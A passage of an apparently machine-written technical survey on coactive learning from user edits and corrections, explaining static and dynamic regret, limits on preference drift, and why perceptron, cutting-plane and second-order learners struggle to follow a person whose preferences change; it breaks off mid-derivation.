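# Learning from corrections when preferences drift or jump: what can be guaranteed, and when real changes are mistaken for noise

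## What is a learner from corrections, and what would it mean for it to keep up with a person?

A learner from corrections is a system that proposes something, receives a better version from a person, and adjusts its next proposal. Search engines, translation tools, robots and writing assistants can learn this way. The usual formal model is coactive learning. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced it for situations in which a person can improve a result but cannot be expected to produce the best possible one. The paper's analysis assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout. In practice, people's preferences change, sometimes slowly and sometimes suddenly, and a learner that has settled on the old ones will keep proposing results that fit them.

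### The protocol

An assistant that drafts emails for a manager can learn from her corrections. In round $t$, the assistant observes a context $x_t$, such as the message to be answered and the sender's name, and proposes an object $y_t$, the draft. The manager edits the draft into a version she prefers, the correction $\bar{y}_t$, and sends it. The assistant then updates its estimate of what she likes before the next round.

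*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) uses email drafting as a motivating case for applying this protocol to language models. The edited text only has to be better than the draft, so a busy manager can fix the two sentences that bother her and leave a mediocre third one alone. Sometimes she changes nothing, which *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) calls an empty edit. That paper also notes that users edit because they need the text themselves, whereas people who label training data usually do it for pay. Corrections are therefore cheap and plentiful, but nobody checks them.

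Some corrections are inferred. If a search engine shows results A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, Shivaswamy and Joachims take B, D, A, C as the ranking the user would have preferred.

### Utility, features and the correction vector

The model represents what the manager wants by a utility function, a number for each email in its context. In the linear version,

$$U_t(x, y) = w^*_t \cdot \phi(x, y).$$

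The feature map $\phi$ turns an email into a list of numbers, and the preference vector $w^*_t$ holds the weight the manager gives each number in round $t$. The assistant knows the features but not the weights. The subscript $t$ is an addition to the original model, which has one vector $w^*$ for all rounds.

Suppose there are two features, each running from −1 to 1: brevity (from long and detailed to terse) and formality (from chatty to formal). The manager's preference vector is (0.8, 0.6), so she likes short, formal emails. The assistant proposes a draft with features (0.2, 0.5), which is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46 to her. She cuts it hard and loosens the tone a little, and the result has features (0.7, 0.4) and utility 0.80. The correction vector is the difference between the two lists of features,

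$$z_t = \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t) = (0.5, -0.1),$$

and its product with the preference vector is the utility she gained, 0.34. The best email on this scale has features (1, 1) and utility 1.4, so her edit recovered 0.34 of a possible 0.94, or about 36%. (Feedback that always recovers at least a fraction α of the gap is called α-informative.)

The assistant sees $z_t$ but not the 0.34. If the edit is a real improvement, the assistant can conclude only that $w^*_t \cdot z_t$ is positive, which rules out half of all possible directions for the preference vector. The vector (0.8, −0.6), which belongs to someone who dislikes formality, fits this edit as well as the true vector. Many corrections are needed to narrow the possible directions. The simplest update rule, the preference perceptron, adds each correction vector to the current estimate.

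Shivaswamy and Joachims also use the fact that $w_t \cdot z_t$ is never positive in their proof. This holds because the assistant proposes the draft that scores highest under its current estimate $w_t$, so no correction can score higher under that estimate. Every correction that carries information therefore conflicts with the estimate, even when the correction is good, so the learner cannot identify a bad correction from that conflict alone.

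How much a person's preferences seem to change also depends partly on what context the feature map includes. A manager may consistently write casually to friends and formally to clients, but to a learner whose features leave out the recipient, her preferences would seem to jump whenever she switched between them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) includes a test based on this idea, in which a user simulated by GPT-4 has different preferences for different kinds of source document, and the agent is not told which kind it is working with.

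### How corrections differ from ratings, choices and demonstrations

If the manager gave each draft a mark out of ten, the assistant would learn how good that draft was but not how to change it. People also find it hard to give such marks consistently, which is one reason Shivaswamy and Joachims don't use them.

In a pairwise choice, the assistant writes two drafts and the manager picks one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method for tuning language models to human judgement, usually uses such choices. Like a correction, a choice shows which of two texts she prefers, but the assistant supplies both texts. If both are too long, the assistant can't learn from her choice that she wants something half the length. When she corrects a draft, she supplies the second text herself and so does part of the exploring. Tucker and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on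 three benchmark tasks, using models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that corrections led to faster learning on all three.

A full demonstration is an email that the manager writes from scratch, exactly as she wants it. It carries more information than a correction, but only if it is her ideal. Misra and colleagues warn that training a model to imitate edits can go wrong when users improve a draft only partly, leaving it far from the best response. They also show that one edit can serve as a demonstration, as a preference for the new text over the old, or as a cost, measured by how much the user had to change. Coactive learning uses the preference reading, which assumes the least about how good the edit is.

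When people correct robots, the moment at which they step in also carries information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the corrected motion with the planned one worked well for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behaviour just before the intervention was more useful for predicting corrections. An emailed draft arrives all at once, so this second signal is mostly missing in the manager's case.

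### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the total utility a learner loses relative to a benchmark over $T$ rounds. (Shivaswamy and Joachims divide by $T$ and report the average.) Once preferences change, the choice of benchmark strongly affects the regret.

Static regret takes the person's preferences to be fixed. The comparison is with the best results that a single preference vector, held constant for all rounds, would have produced. Dynamic regret judges each round by the preferences the person holds in that round:

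$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ U_t(x_t, y^*_t) - U_t(x_t, y_t) \right],$$

where $y^*_t$ is the best object under $w^*_t$. If $w^*_t$ never changes, the two totals are the same.

Now suppose a client complains after round two that the manager's emails are curt and stiff, so from round three she wants them long and friendly. Her preference vector changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.8, −0.6). Assistant A proposes a short, formal draft with features (1, 1) in every round. Assistant B does the same for the first three rounds, then switches to a long, friendly draft with features (−1, −1).

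| Round | Preference vector | Best possible utility | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 4 | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 5.6 | 0 | 2.8 |

Any style that stays the same for all four rounds earns a total of 0, because its gains in one half cancel its losses in the other. Assistant A therefore has a static regret of 0, even though half of its drafts are the opposite of what the manager wants. Its dynamic regret is 5.6. Assistant B has a static regret of −2.8, since it did better than any fixed style could, and a dynamic regret of 2.8, all from the first round after the manager's preferences changed. Scoring every round by the manager's original preferences would be an even worse measure, because Assistant A would still have a regret of 0 and Assistant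 B would have a regret of 2.8 for adapting.

Keeping up with a person, then, means low dynamic regret. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) describes guarantees on dynamic regret as strictly stronger than guarantees on static regret, because the sequence of comparators can either stay constant or change.

### Three ways to limit change

Ideally dynamic regret would be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Without some limit on change this is impossible in the worst case, as *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes. In the email example, if the manager tossed a coin every morning to decide between curt and chatty, her past edits would be worthless as a guide, and an assistant would lose 1.4 per round on average for ever. Every positive result about changing preferences therefore assumes some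 limit on change, and three are common.

A per-round cap allows the preference vector to move by at most ε between one round and the next. A path length limits the total distance over all rounds:

$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert w^*_t - w^*_{t-1} \rVert.$$

A switch count $S$ limits the number of rounds at which the vector changes at all, whatever the size of the change. (Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, define their $S$ as one more than this, so that a person who never changes has $S = 1$.)

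The three can differ completely. Each of the three histories below lasts 1,001 rounds and starts from the manager's original vector (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

| History | Largest step (ε) | Path length ($P_T$) | Switch count ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete reversal to (−0.8, −0.6) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A thousand steps of 0.002 in a straight line to (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.002 | 2 | 1,000 |
| A thousand steps of 0.002, alternately away and back | 0.002 | 2 | 1,000 |

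Path length is the same in all three. The first two end in the same place, and the third ends where it began.

The second history is easier for the assistant. In it, the manager's taste fades to indifference over 500 rounds and only then turns into its opposite. If the assistant takes ten rounds to notice that the best draft is now the long, friendly one, it loses about 0.3 in total, because she hardly cares at that stage. After a sudden reversal, it loses 28 over ten rounds of the wrong style.

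If the preference vector is never longer than 1, a single change can cover a distance of at most 2, so a limit on $S$ also limits $P_T$. But a limit on $P_T$ does not limit $S$, so the common tactic of cutting the history at the switch points and treating each stretch as stable fails for slow drift. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) observes that the comparator may move a tiny amount in every round, which makes the cuts uninformative. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to replace a drifting path with a staircase that stays fixed until the true vector has moved more than some tolerance away, then jumps to it. The number of jumps is at most the path length divided by the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, at most 20 jumps replace the manager's thousand small steps, but this introduces an error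 of up to 0.1 in every round.

All three limits are sometimes called "bounded drift", which causes much confusion. A guarantee that assumes a path length of at most 2 covers the manager's overnight reversal, but one that assumes steps of at most 0.002 does not. Small steps also add up over long periods, so a per-round cap of 0.002 allows a path length of 2 over 1,001 rounds and 200 over 100,001. A claim about bounded drift therefore means little unless it specifies whether the ​drift is at most ε per round or at most $P_T$ in total.

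### Outliers and abrupt shifts

An abrupt shift is a large, lasting change in the preference vector from one round to the next. The round at which it happens is the change-point. An outlier is a single correction that does not reflect the person's preferences at all, such as a slip, a joke, or an edit by a colleague using the manager's account.

Bad corrections are common enough to matter. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested corrections that a program deduced from clicks, using data from 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions with Google. Five assessors judged how relevant the results were. The inferred ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries, no different on about 30%, and worse on about 10%. Deliberate edits to an email may well be more reliable than corrections deduced from clicks, but the study did not measure them.

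A correction can also mislead when the person fully intends it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which also brings the arms closer together. A robot that interprets this push in isolation will infer that the person wants the bag squeezed, a mistake it would have avoided by interpreting the push together with the next one.

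The same difficulty arises after a shift. Suppose the assistant has learned the manager's preferences exactly, and for weeks she has sent its short, formal drafts unedited. It then proposes another, with features (1, 1), and she returns a long, friendly email with features (−0.5, −0.5), so the correction vector is (−1.5, −1.5). She may have pasted in a reply meant for a friend, or she may have decided to write differently from now on because the client complained yesterday. The edit makes the email worse by 2.1 under her old preferences but better by 2.1 under the new ones, which is three quarters of the way to the best draft available. The assistant receives the same numbers in both cases, so no update rule that works only from the drafts and edits so far can treat them differently. A rule that limits the influence of corrections far from what the learner expects, as outlier-robust updates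 do, will limit this one either way.

A slip and a change of mind look different only in later rounds. The manager sends the next short, formal draft unedited if her correction was a slip, but if she has changed her mind, she has to rewrite that draft too, and each further draft in the old style adds another 2.8 to her editing effort.

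## What is guaranteed when preferences stay fixed, and what breaks when they do not?

The strongest results on learning from corrections assume that the person's preferences never change. If they don't, and the manager's edits improve the drafts by enough, the average utility her assistant loses per round keeps shrinking. The newest result also limits the total loss, no matter how many rounds there are. All of these results assume that a single preference vector $w^*$ explains every correction, and some of the learners with the best rates recover worst when no such vector exists.

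### How good a correction has to be

A manager who fixed one comma in every draft would always be improving it, but the assistant would learn very little from her. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, therefore compare each correction with the largest improvement that was possible. Strictly α-informative feedback, which always recovers at least a fraction α of that improvement, satisfies

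$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha \left[ U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \right], \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

People don't always manage this, so the general definition adds a slack $\xi_t$ in each round:

$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) = \alpha \left[ U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \right] - \xi_t.$$

The manager's edit in the earlier example gained 0.34 out of a possible 0.94. With α = 0.5 it had to gain 0.47, so its slack is 0.13. With α = 0.2 it had to gain only 0.19, so its slack is −0.15.

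Any correction satisfies the second equation for some value of $\xi_t$, so the equation restricts corrections only if we assume the slacks are small. In their 2012 paper, Shivaswamy and Joachims allowed only slacks of zero or more. The 2015 version also allows negative slacks, so an edit that improves more than required in one round can make up for one that improves too little in another. A weaker version of the definition requires the equation to hold only on average over the different edits the person might have made.

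The assistant does not need to know α, which appears only in the analysis. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) extend the assumption to other kinds of feedback for robots, such as a choice between two actions or an instruction to avoid doors. They point out that nobody can calculate α in practice.

### The preference perceptron

The preference perceptron starts with the estimate $w_1 = 0$ and adds each correction vector to it:

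$$w_{t+1} = w_t + z_t.$$

In the email example, all drafts tie in round one, so the assistant picks one arbitrarily, (0.2, 0.5). The manager's edit gives the correction vector (0.5, −0.1), which becomes the new estimate. The highest-scoring draft is now (1, −1), terse and chatty, which is worth 0.2 to her. She makes the tone neutral, (1, 0), and gains 0.6, half the possible gain. Adding the correction vector (0, 1) changes the estimate to (0.5, 0.9), and the next draft is (1, 1), the best one. The assistant reaches it after two partial edits, neither of which produced the ideal email. This is an easy case, with two features and the same options every time.

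For any $w^*$ and any α, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the perceptron's average regret is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R \lVert w^* \rVert}{\alpha \sqrt{T}},$$

where $R$ is the greatest length that a feature vector can have. The proof compares how long the estimate can grow with how far it must have moved towards $w^*$.

The squared length of the estimate after an update is

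$$\lVert w_{t+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert w_t \rVert^2 + 2\, w_t \cdot z_t + \lVert z_t \rVert^2.$$

The middle term is never positive, because the proposal had the highest score under $w_t$. The last term is at most $4R^2$, because $z_t$ is the difference of two vectors of length at most $R$. The squared length therefore grows by at most $4R^2$ per round, so after $T$ rounds the estimate has length at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

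The product of the final estimate with $w^*$ is

$$w^* \cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^* \cdot z_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \right],$$

which is the total utility that the person gained by correcting. (In the example, (0.8, 0.6) · (0.5, 0.9) = 0.94, which is 0.34 + 0.6.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths, so

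$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \right] \le 2R \lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{T}.$$

Replacing each gain on the left with α times the gap minus the slack, and then dividing by $\alpha T$, gives the bound.

Large gains must therefore become rare, since at most about $\sqrt{T}$ of them can occur in $T$ rounds. If every correction recovers a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best option, large gains are rare only if the proposals are already close to the best. In the email example, $R$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and $w^*$ has length 1. If the manager always recovers at least 36% of the gap, the bound is about 0.25 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000, on a scale where the worst possible draft loses 2.8. The slack term does not shrink in this way, so an average slack of 0.05 would add 0.14 to the bound however long the assistant kept learning.

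### Why the rate cannot be better in general

Shivaswamy and Joachims also construct a problem in which every coactive learner has an average regret of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. There are $T$ features, and only feature $t$ matters in round $t$. The learner chooses +1 or −1 for that feature, and the person always returns the opposite. All of these corrections are consistent with one preference vector of length 1, whose entry for each feature is $1/\sqrt{T}$ with the opposite sign to the learner's choice. Each correction is the best possible object, so α is 1 and there is no slack. The learner loses $2/\sqrt{T}$ in every round, which is exactly the perceptron's upper bound for this problem.

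The construction works because learning about one feature doesn't help the learner with the next. An assistant with a fixed list of features would eventually run out of new ones, and Shivaswamy and Joachims left open whether better rates are possible in that case.

### Evidence that corrections are improvements

The click study described earlier tests the most basic part of Shivaswamy and Joachims' assumption. The students averaged 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. To infer a correction, the researchers took the ranking for the first query and moved to the top everything the student had clicked on while answering the question. They scored each ranking with a standard measure that combines the assessors' relevance judgements and gives more weight to results near the top. About 60% of the inferred rankings were better than the originals, about 10% were worse, and the rest tied. In 88%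 of the ties, the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing, and a learner can easily recognise and ignore such cases.

A bad proposal leaves more room for improvement, but it may also make good results harder to find. In the study, about a third of the students received the top ten results in reverse order, and another third received them with the top two swapped. The inferred corrections were still mostly improvements in all groups.

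These numbers concern the direction of the improvement, so they are weak evidence about the size of α. The assessors' judgement of relevance also served as a proxy for the students' own preferences, and preferences had little time to change over ten questions.

Simulations show how the slack term behaves. Shivaswamy and Joachims ran the perceptron on a Yahoo web-search dataset and on film ratings. When simulated users gave strictly α-informative corrections, average regret approached zero for α of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and regret at 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret at 1. When the search corrections were instead based on human relevance labels, which no linear utility function fits exactly, average regret levelled off above zero. A simulated user who inspected 25 results did slightly worse than one who inspected 10, because inspecting more results gave label errors more chances to promote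 the wrong page. Random errors did less harm if the corrections were still good on average. In one test the simulated user sometimes returned one of five random objects, but regret approached zero.

### Faster rates with a fixed number of features

Online inverse linear optimisation is nearly the same problem. A learner recommends an item from a menu, then sees which item an expert chose. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give the example of a medical resident who watches a senior physician choose treatments and gradually learns how the physician weighs benefits against side effects. In the standard version, the expert always picks the best item, so the expert's choice amounts to a correction with α = 1. The menu can change every round, but the number of features, $d$, stays the same.

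Successive methods for this problem have slowed the growth of total regret with $T$. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) trace this work back to a 2017 method by Bärmann and colleagues, which uses gradient steps much like the perceptron's and, like the perceptron, has total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Besbes and colleagues reduced this to $d^4 \log T$ in 2021.

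Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, then reached $d \log T$ with a geometric method. Their learner keeps the region of all vectors that could still be $w^*$. Each choice by the expert cuts off a piece, just as the manager's first edit ruled out half of all directions. The learner uses the region's centre of gravity as its estimate, because any straight cut through that point removes a substantial share of the volume. To reach $d \log T$, it first expands the region by a margin of $1/T$. Without the margin, the limit on total regret does not depend on $T$, but it grows faster than exponentially with the number of features.

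The region gets a new boundary with each correction, so the computation becomes slower and slower. Sakaue and colleagues get the same $d \log T$ with a cost per round that does not grow. Their proof is short. Let

$$r_t = (w^* - w_t) \cdot z_t,$$

which is at least the utility lost in round $t$, because $w_t \cdot z_t$ is never positive. The algorithm they use, the online Newton step, comes with a guarantee of the form

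$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \le \frac{C\, d \log T}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2$$

for a constant $C$ and a suitable learning rate $\eta$. In most online problems the last sum can be as large as $T$, and the best choice of $\eta$ then gives a rate of roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Here, though, the expert's choice is optimal, so $r_t$ lies between zero and some maximum $B$, and $r_t^2$ is at most $B r_t$. With $\eta = 1/(5B)$, the last term is at most a fifth of the sum on the left. Subtracting it leaves a total of order $B d \log T$.

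Even $\log T$ grows for ever. Earlier in 2026 Dewasurendra removed it and obtained total regret of order $d$, but with a method whose cost per round is $T$ raised to a power proportional to $d$. Cai and colleagues reach the same order with about $d^2$ arithmetic operations per round and one search for the highest-scoring item. (They report that an AI system for mathematical research found the main proof from a single prompt, and that they verified it themselves.)

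Their learner keeps a matrix $H_t$ that records how much it has learned in each direction. At the start $H_1$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. If $v_t$ is the correction vector scaled to length 1, the updates are

$$s_t = \sqrt{v_t^\top H_t^{-1} v_t}, \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + \frac{\tau}{s_t} v_t v_t^\top, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta H_{t+1}^{-1} v_t,$$

where $\tau$ and $\eta$ are constants. The number $s_t$ is 1 for a completely new direction and close to 0 for a familiar one. The learner therefore takes long steps where it knows little and short steps where it has already had many corrections.

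The proof follows $D_t$, the distance between the estimate and $w^*$ as measured by $H_t$. With $r_t$ now computed from $v_t$ instead of $z_t$, each round satisfies

$$D_{t+1}^2 \le D_t^2 - \eta r_t + \eta^2 s_t^2.$$

Summed over all rounds, $r_t$ is at most $D_1^2/\eta + \eta \sum s_t^2$. Cai and colleagues bound the sum of $s_t^2$ by tracking the trace of $H_t^{-1/2}$, which starts at $d$, can't go below zero, and falls by at least $\tau s_t^2 / 4$ in every round. The sum of $s_t^2$ is therefore at most $4d/\tau$, however many rounds there are. If $w^*$ and the feature vectors are no longer than 1, total regret never exceeds $22d$.

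The important new step is dividing by $s_t$ in the update of $H_t$. In one dimension, this division makes $s_t^2$ fall like $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$, so the sum is finite instead of growing like $\log T$.

A regret bound that grows with the number of rounds, $T$, can stay below a constant bound for many rounds. For perfect corrections and vectors of length 1, the perceptron's bound on total regret is $2\sqrt{T}$. With two features, this stays below Cai and colleagues' constant bound of 44 until round 484. With 100 features, their bound is 2,200, and the perceptron's stays below it until round 1,210,000. Their bound may also be looser than necessary, since the best known lower bound for vectors of length 1 is only of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

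### When the response is only as good as the proposal

Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always picks the best item, which is a strong assumption and doesn't suit a busy manager. Their proof uses it only to show that $w^* \cdot z_t$ is not negative. That holds whenever the manager's version is at least as good as the draft by her own standards, so the proof also covers partial edits. With partial edits, however, their total counts the difference between the draft and her version, whereas the perceptron's bound counts the difference between the draft and the best possible email.

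Regret against the user's response can be low even when the assistant's drafts are much worse than the best possible ones. Suppose the assistant has settled on terse, chatty emails, (1, −1), and the manager sends every draft unedited because fixing the tone is too much trouble. Her version is the same as the assistant's, so regret against her response is zero, but each email is worth 0.2 instead of 1.4.

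No algorithm can avoid this without further assumptions. Sakaue and colleagues give the example of a person whose actions are all zero, so the learner finds out nothing about $w^*$. When the person's choices may be suboptimal, they too measure regret against those choices. Gollapudi and colleagues show that the problem persists even if the person must return something at least as good as every option the learner lists. In their construction the learner lists two options, and for any algorithm, regret against the best option can still grow in proportion to $T$ until it is exponentially large in $d$.

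If corrections are α-informative, meaning each recovers at least a fraction α of the possible improvement, the loss relative to the best email is at most $1/\alpha$ times the manager's gain from editing. Dividing Cai and colleagues' limit by α, as in the last step of the perceptron's proof, gives a total loss of at most $22d/\alpha$ relative to the best possible emails. For strictly α-informative corrections, this would settle the question that Shivaswamy and Joachims left open about a fixed number of features.

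### Language models and a stable editor

All of these learners need a known list of features and a utility that is linear in them. Misra and colleagues assume neither in their theory of fine-tuning language models from user edits. They model the user as an unknown distribution $q(y' \mid x, y)$, the probability that she edits response $y$ into $y'$ in context $x$. Regret depends on how much she has to edit, with a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point.

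Their main assumption about the user, which they call the balance equation, connects her edits to an optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

If the optimal policy is three times as likely to write version B as version A, the user is three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. She can make mistakes, but her edits improve the draft more often than not. The theory also assumes that she has some chance of reaching the best response from any draft. This loosely resembles α-informative feedback on average, since both allow some bad edits as long as edits reliably tend to improve the text.

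The distribution $q$ has no time index, so one optimal policy has to account for all the edits in the log. Edits made before and after a change of mind would have to fit the same equation.

Misra and colleagues do allow for users after deployment who differ from those in the log. They train several models offline, each using the edits in a different way, then choose among them with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying different models against using the one that has done best. The algorithm picks the model whose outputs have needed the least editing on average, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. In tests with simulated users on two tasks, this method did better than models trained on a single kind of feedback. It handles a mismatch between the log and the new users, but the averages include every round since deployment. If a user changed her mind after a thousand emails, her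 earlier edits would continue to dominate the choice of model for a long time.

### What the perceptron's bound is worth after a change

Suppose the manager's preferences reverse halfway through $T$ rounds, from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.8, −0.6). The perceptron's theorem still holds, since it applies to any vector and any corrections, but the whole change is counted as slack.

If $w^*$ is the original vector and the assistant adapts at once, then in the second half it writes long, friendly emails, and the manager sends them unedited. By her old preferences, each email is 2.8 worse than the best, and her empty edits recover none of that loss, so the slack is $2.8\alpha$ per round. Over $T/2$ rounds the total is $1.4\alpha T$, and the slack term in the bound is 1.4 however long the assistant runs. The regret that the theorem bounds is no more useful, because it is measured by the old preferences throughout,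 which gives even a perfect assistant an average regret of 1.4 per round. Setting $w^*$ to the average of the two vectors doesn't help either, because that average is zero. All emails are then equally good, and the bound reduces to $0 \le 0$.

A bound on dynamic regret would have to add up $w^*_t \cdot z_t$, the gain in each round by the preferences of that round. When $w^*_t$ changes, this sum is no longer the product of the final estimate with any single vector, and the proof stops there. (Dynamic-regret bounds need extra assumptions about how far the vector moves.)

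None of these papers analyses a change in the person's preferences, so the rest of this comparison is inferred from their algorithms unless a source is cited.

The perceptron performs better than its theorem suggests when preferences change. After the two edits in the example, its estimate was (0.5, 0.9). If the manager then reverses her preferences and changes a draft of (1, 1) to (−0.5, −0.5), the estimate becomes (−1, −0.6), and the next draft is the long, friendly one she wants. One correction is enough because the estimate vector was still short.

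A long history can make the estimate harder to turn. After $s$ rounds it may have a length of up to $2R\sqrt{s}$, while each correction still moves it by at most $2R$. Starting the proof again at the change-point, with the new vector $w'$ and the old estimate, gives a limit on the total utility the manager can gain from corrections over the next $n$ rounds:

$$2R \lVert w' \rVert \left( \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{s + n} \right).$$

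If her corrections are α-informative under the new preferences and the drafts keep falling short by some fixed amount, her gains grow in proportion to $n$ and would exceed this limit after a number of rounds proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. The drafts must therefore have improved by then. The assistant recovers, though one with a hundred times as much history might take ten times as long.

### Regions that no longer contain the answer

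A cutting-plane learner may never recover from a change in preferences, because in its simplest form it discards every preference vector that contradicts a correction. The manager's first edit, with correction vector (0.5, −0.1), rules out (−0.8, −0.6) because their dot product is negative (−0.34). That was correct at the time, but when she later adopts exactly those preferences, the algorithm has no way to restore the discarded vector.

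Her next correction, (−1.5, −1.5), conflicts with the first two. The only vector consistent with all three is zero, which ranks all emails equally, so the learner has lost both the old preferences and the new ones. The contradiction is at least detectable, but a single mistaken edit would produce the same one.

The method of Gollapudi and colleagues makes each cut through its current estimate, which lies inside the region, so part of the region always remains and the contradiction stays hidden. Every later estimate has to lie in what remains, and the region keeps shrinking around vectors that no longer describe the manager.

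### Steps that become too short

Second-order and variable-metric learners, such as the online Newton step and the method of Cai and colleagues, do not keep such a region. Their problem is that $H_t$, or a similar matrix, only grows, so they take shorter and shorter steps in directions with many past corrections, whether or not the person has changed.

How serious this is depends on how fast the steps shrink. With an ordinary second-order update, steps in a single direction that has been corrected many times shrink roughly like $1/t$. The sum of these steps grows without limit, so the estimate can still move any distance, but the time it needs is proportional to the length of the history. An assistant that had learned for ten times as long would take about ten times as long to reverse its estimate.

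With Cai and colleagues' update, the steps shrink like $1/t^2$, so their sum is finite. This removes $\log T$ from the regret, but it also limits how far the estimate can ever move. Cai and colleagues point out this limit for false feedback, not for changed preferences. An adversary can mislead the learner until the remaining steps are too small to correct the estimate. Even if the adversary answers honestly from then on, the loss still grows in proportion to $T$. They add that no schedule of step sizes removes the limit. A change of mind has the same structure, because the manager's old corrections are false by her new standards and all her later ones are honest.

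A one-dimensional version of the guessing game behind their proof shows how quickly this can happen. The learner has to find a hidden number between −1 and 1. It starts at 0 and is told after each guess whether to move up or down. The paper's constants for this case are $\eta \approx 0.29$ and $\tau = 1/6$. If the hidden number is 1, the guess passes it in the sixth round and then moves back and forth around it in shrinking steps. After 40 rounds, all the remaining steps add up to only about 0.8, so if the hidden number then changes to −1, the guess never gets below about 0.2. The learner loses more than 1 in every later round, even though every answer it receives is correct.

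An email assistant would use up its travel more slowly than this. When the manager sends a draft unedited, there is no correction vector, so $H_t$ stays the same. A preference that the assistant learned early and never got wrong again therefore adds little to $H_t$. Most of the growth comes from close trade-offs, such as how much formality she will give up for a shorter email. The assistant could still take long steps if she reversed a preference that had rarely needed correcting, but it would be slowest to follow a change in the trade-off she had corrected most often.

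## What can be guaranteed when preferences drift within a limit?

When preferences drift, a learner's average loss can still shrink towards zero if the path length $P_T$, the total distance the preference vector moves, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the vector keeps moving by a fixed amount every round, some loss can remain forever, whatever the learner does.

### A bound for partial corrections

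Unlike the perceptron's proof, Zinkevich's 2003 analysis of gradient descent compares the estimate with a different vector in every round. It needs the estimate to stay within a bounded region, so the update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = \Pi_W\left( w_t + \eta z_t \right), \qquad w_1 = 0.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $W$ is the maximum length of the person's preference vector. $\Pi_W$ shortens the new estimate to length $W$ if it is longer. Without $\Pi_W$, the update would be the preference perceptron, because multiplying every weight by $\eta$ doesn't change which draft scores highest.

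If a correction is α-informative with slack $\xi_t$, the utility lost in round $t$ equals $(w^*_t \cdot z_t + \xi_t)/\alpha$. Since $w_t \cdot z_t$ is never positive, subtracting it can only make the total larger:

$$U_t(x_t, y^*_t) - U_t(x_t, y_t) \le \frac{r_t + \xi_t}{\alpha}, \qquad r_t = (w^*_t - w_t) \cdot z_t.$$

It remains to limit the sum of $r_t$. Since $w^*_t$ has length at most $W$, shortening the estimate never takes it further from $w^*_t$. Correction vectors have length at most $2R$, so

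$$\lVert w_{t+1} - w^*_t \rVert^2 \le \lVert w_t - w^*_t \rVert^2 - 2\eta r_t + 4\eta^2 R^2.$$

Whenever $r_t$ is large, then, the estimate moves closer to the person's current preferences. Rearranging gives

$$r_t \le \frac{\lVert w_t - w^*_t \rVert^2 - \lVert w_{t+1} - w^*_t \rVert^2}{2\eta} + 2\eta R^2.$$

If the person's preferences were fixed, the squared distances would cancel when summed over all rounds, leaving at most the starting distance, $W^2$. With changing preferences, each round from the second onwards leaves a remainder of

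$$\lVert w_t - w^*_t \rVert^2 - \lVert w_t - w^*_{t-1} \rVert^2.$$

The estimate is the same in both terms, and only the target has moved. A difference of two squares is the difference of the two distances times their sum. The distances differ by at most the step from $w^*_{t-1}$ to $w^*_t$, and neither is more than $2W$, so the remainder is at most $4W$ times the step. Over all rounds the remainders add up to at most $4W P_T$, which gives

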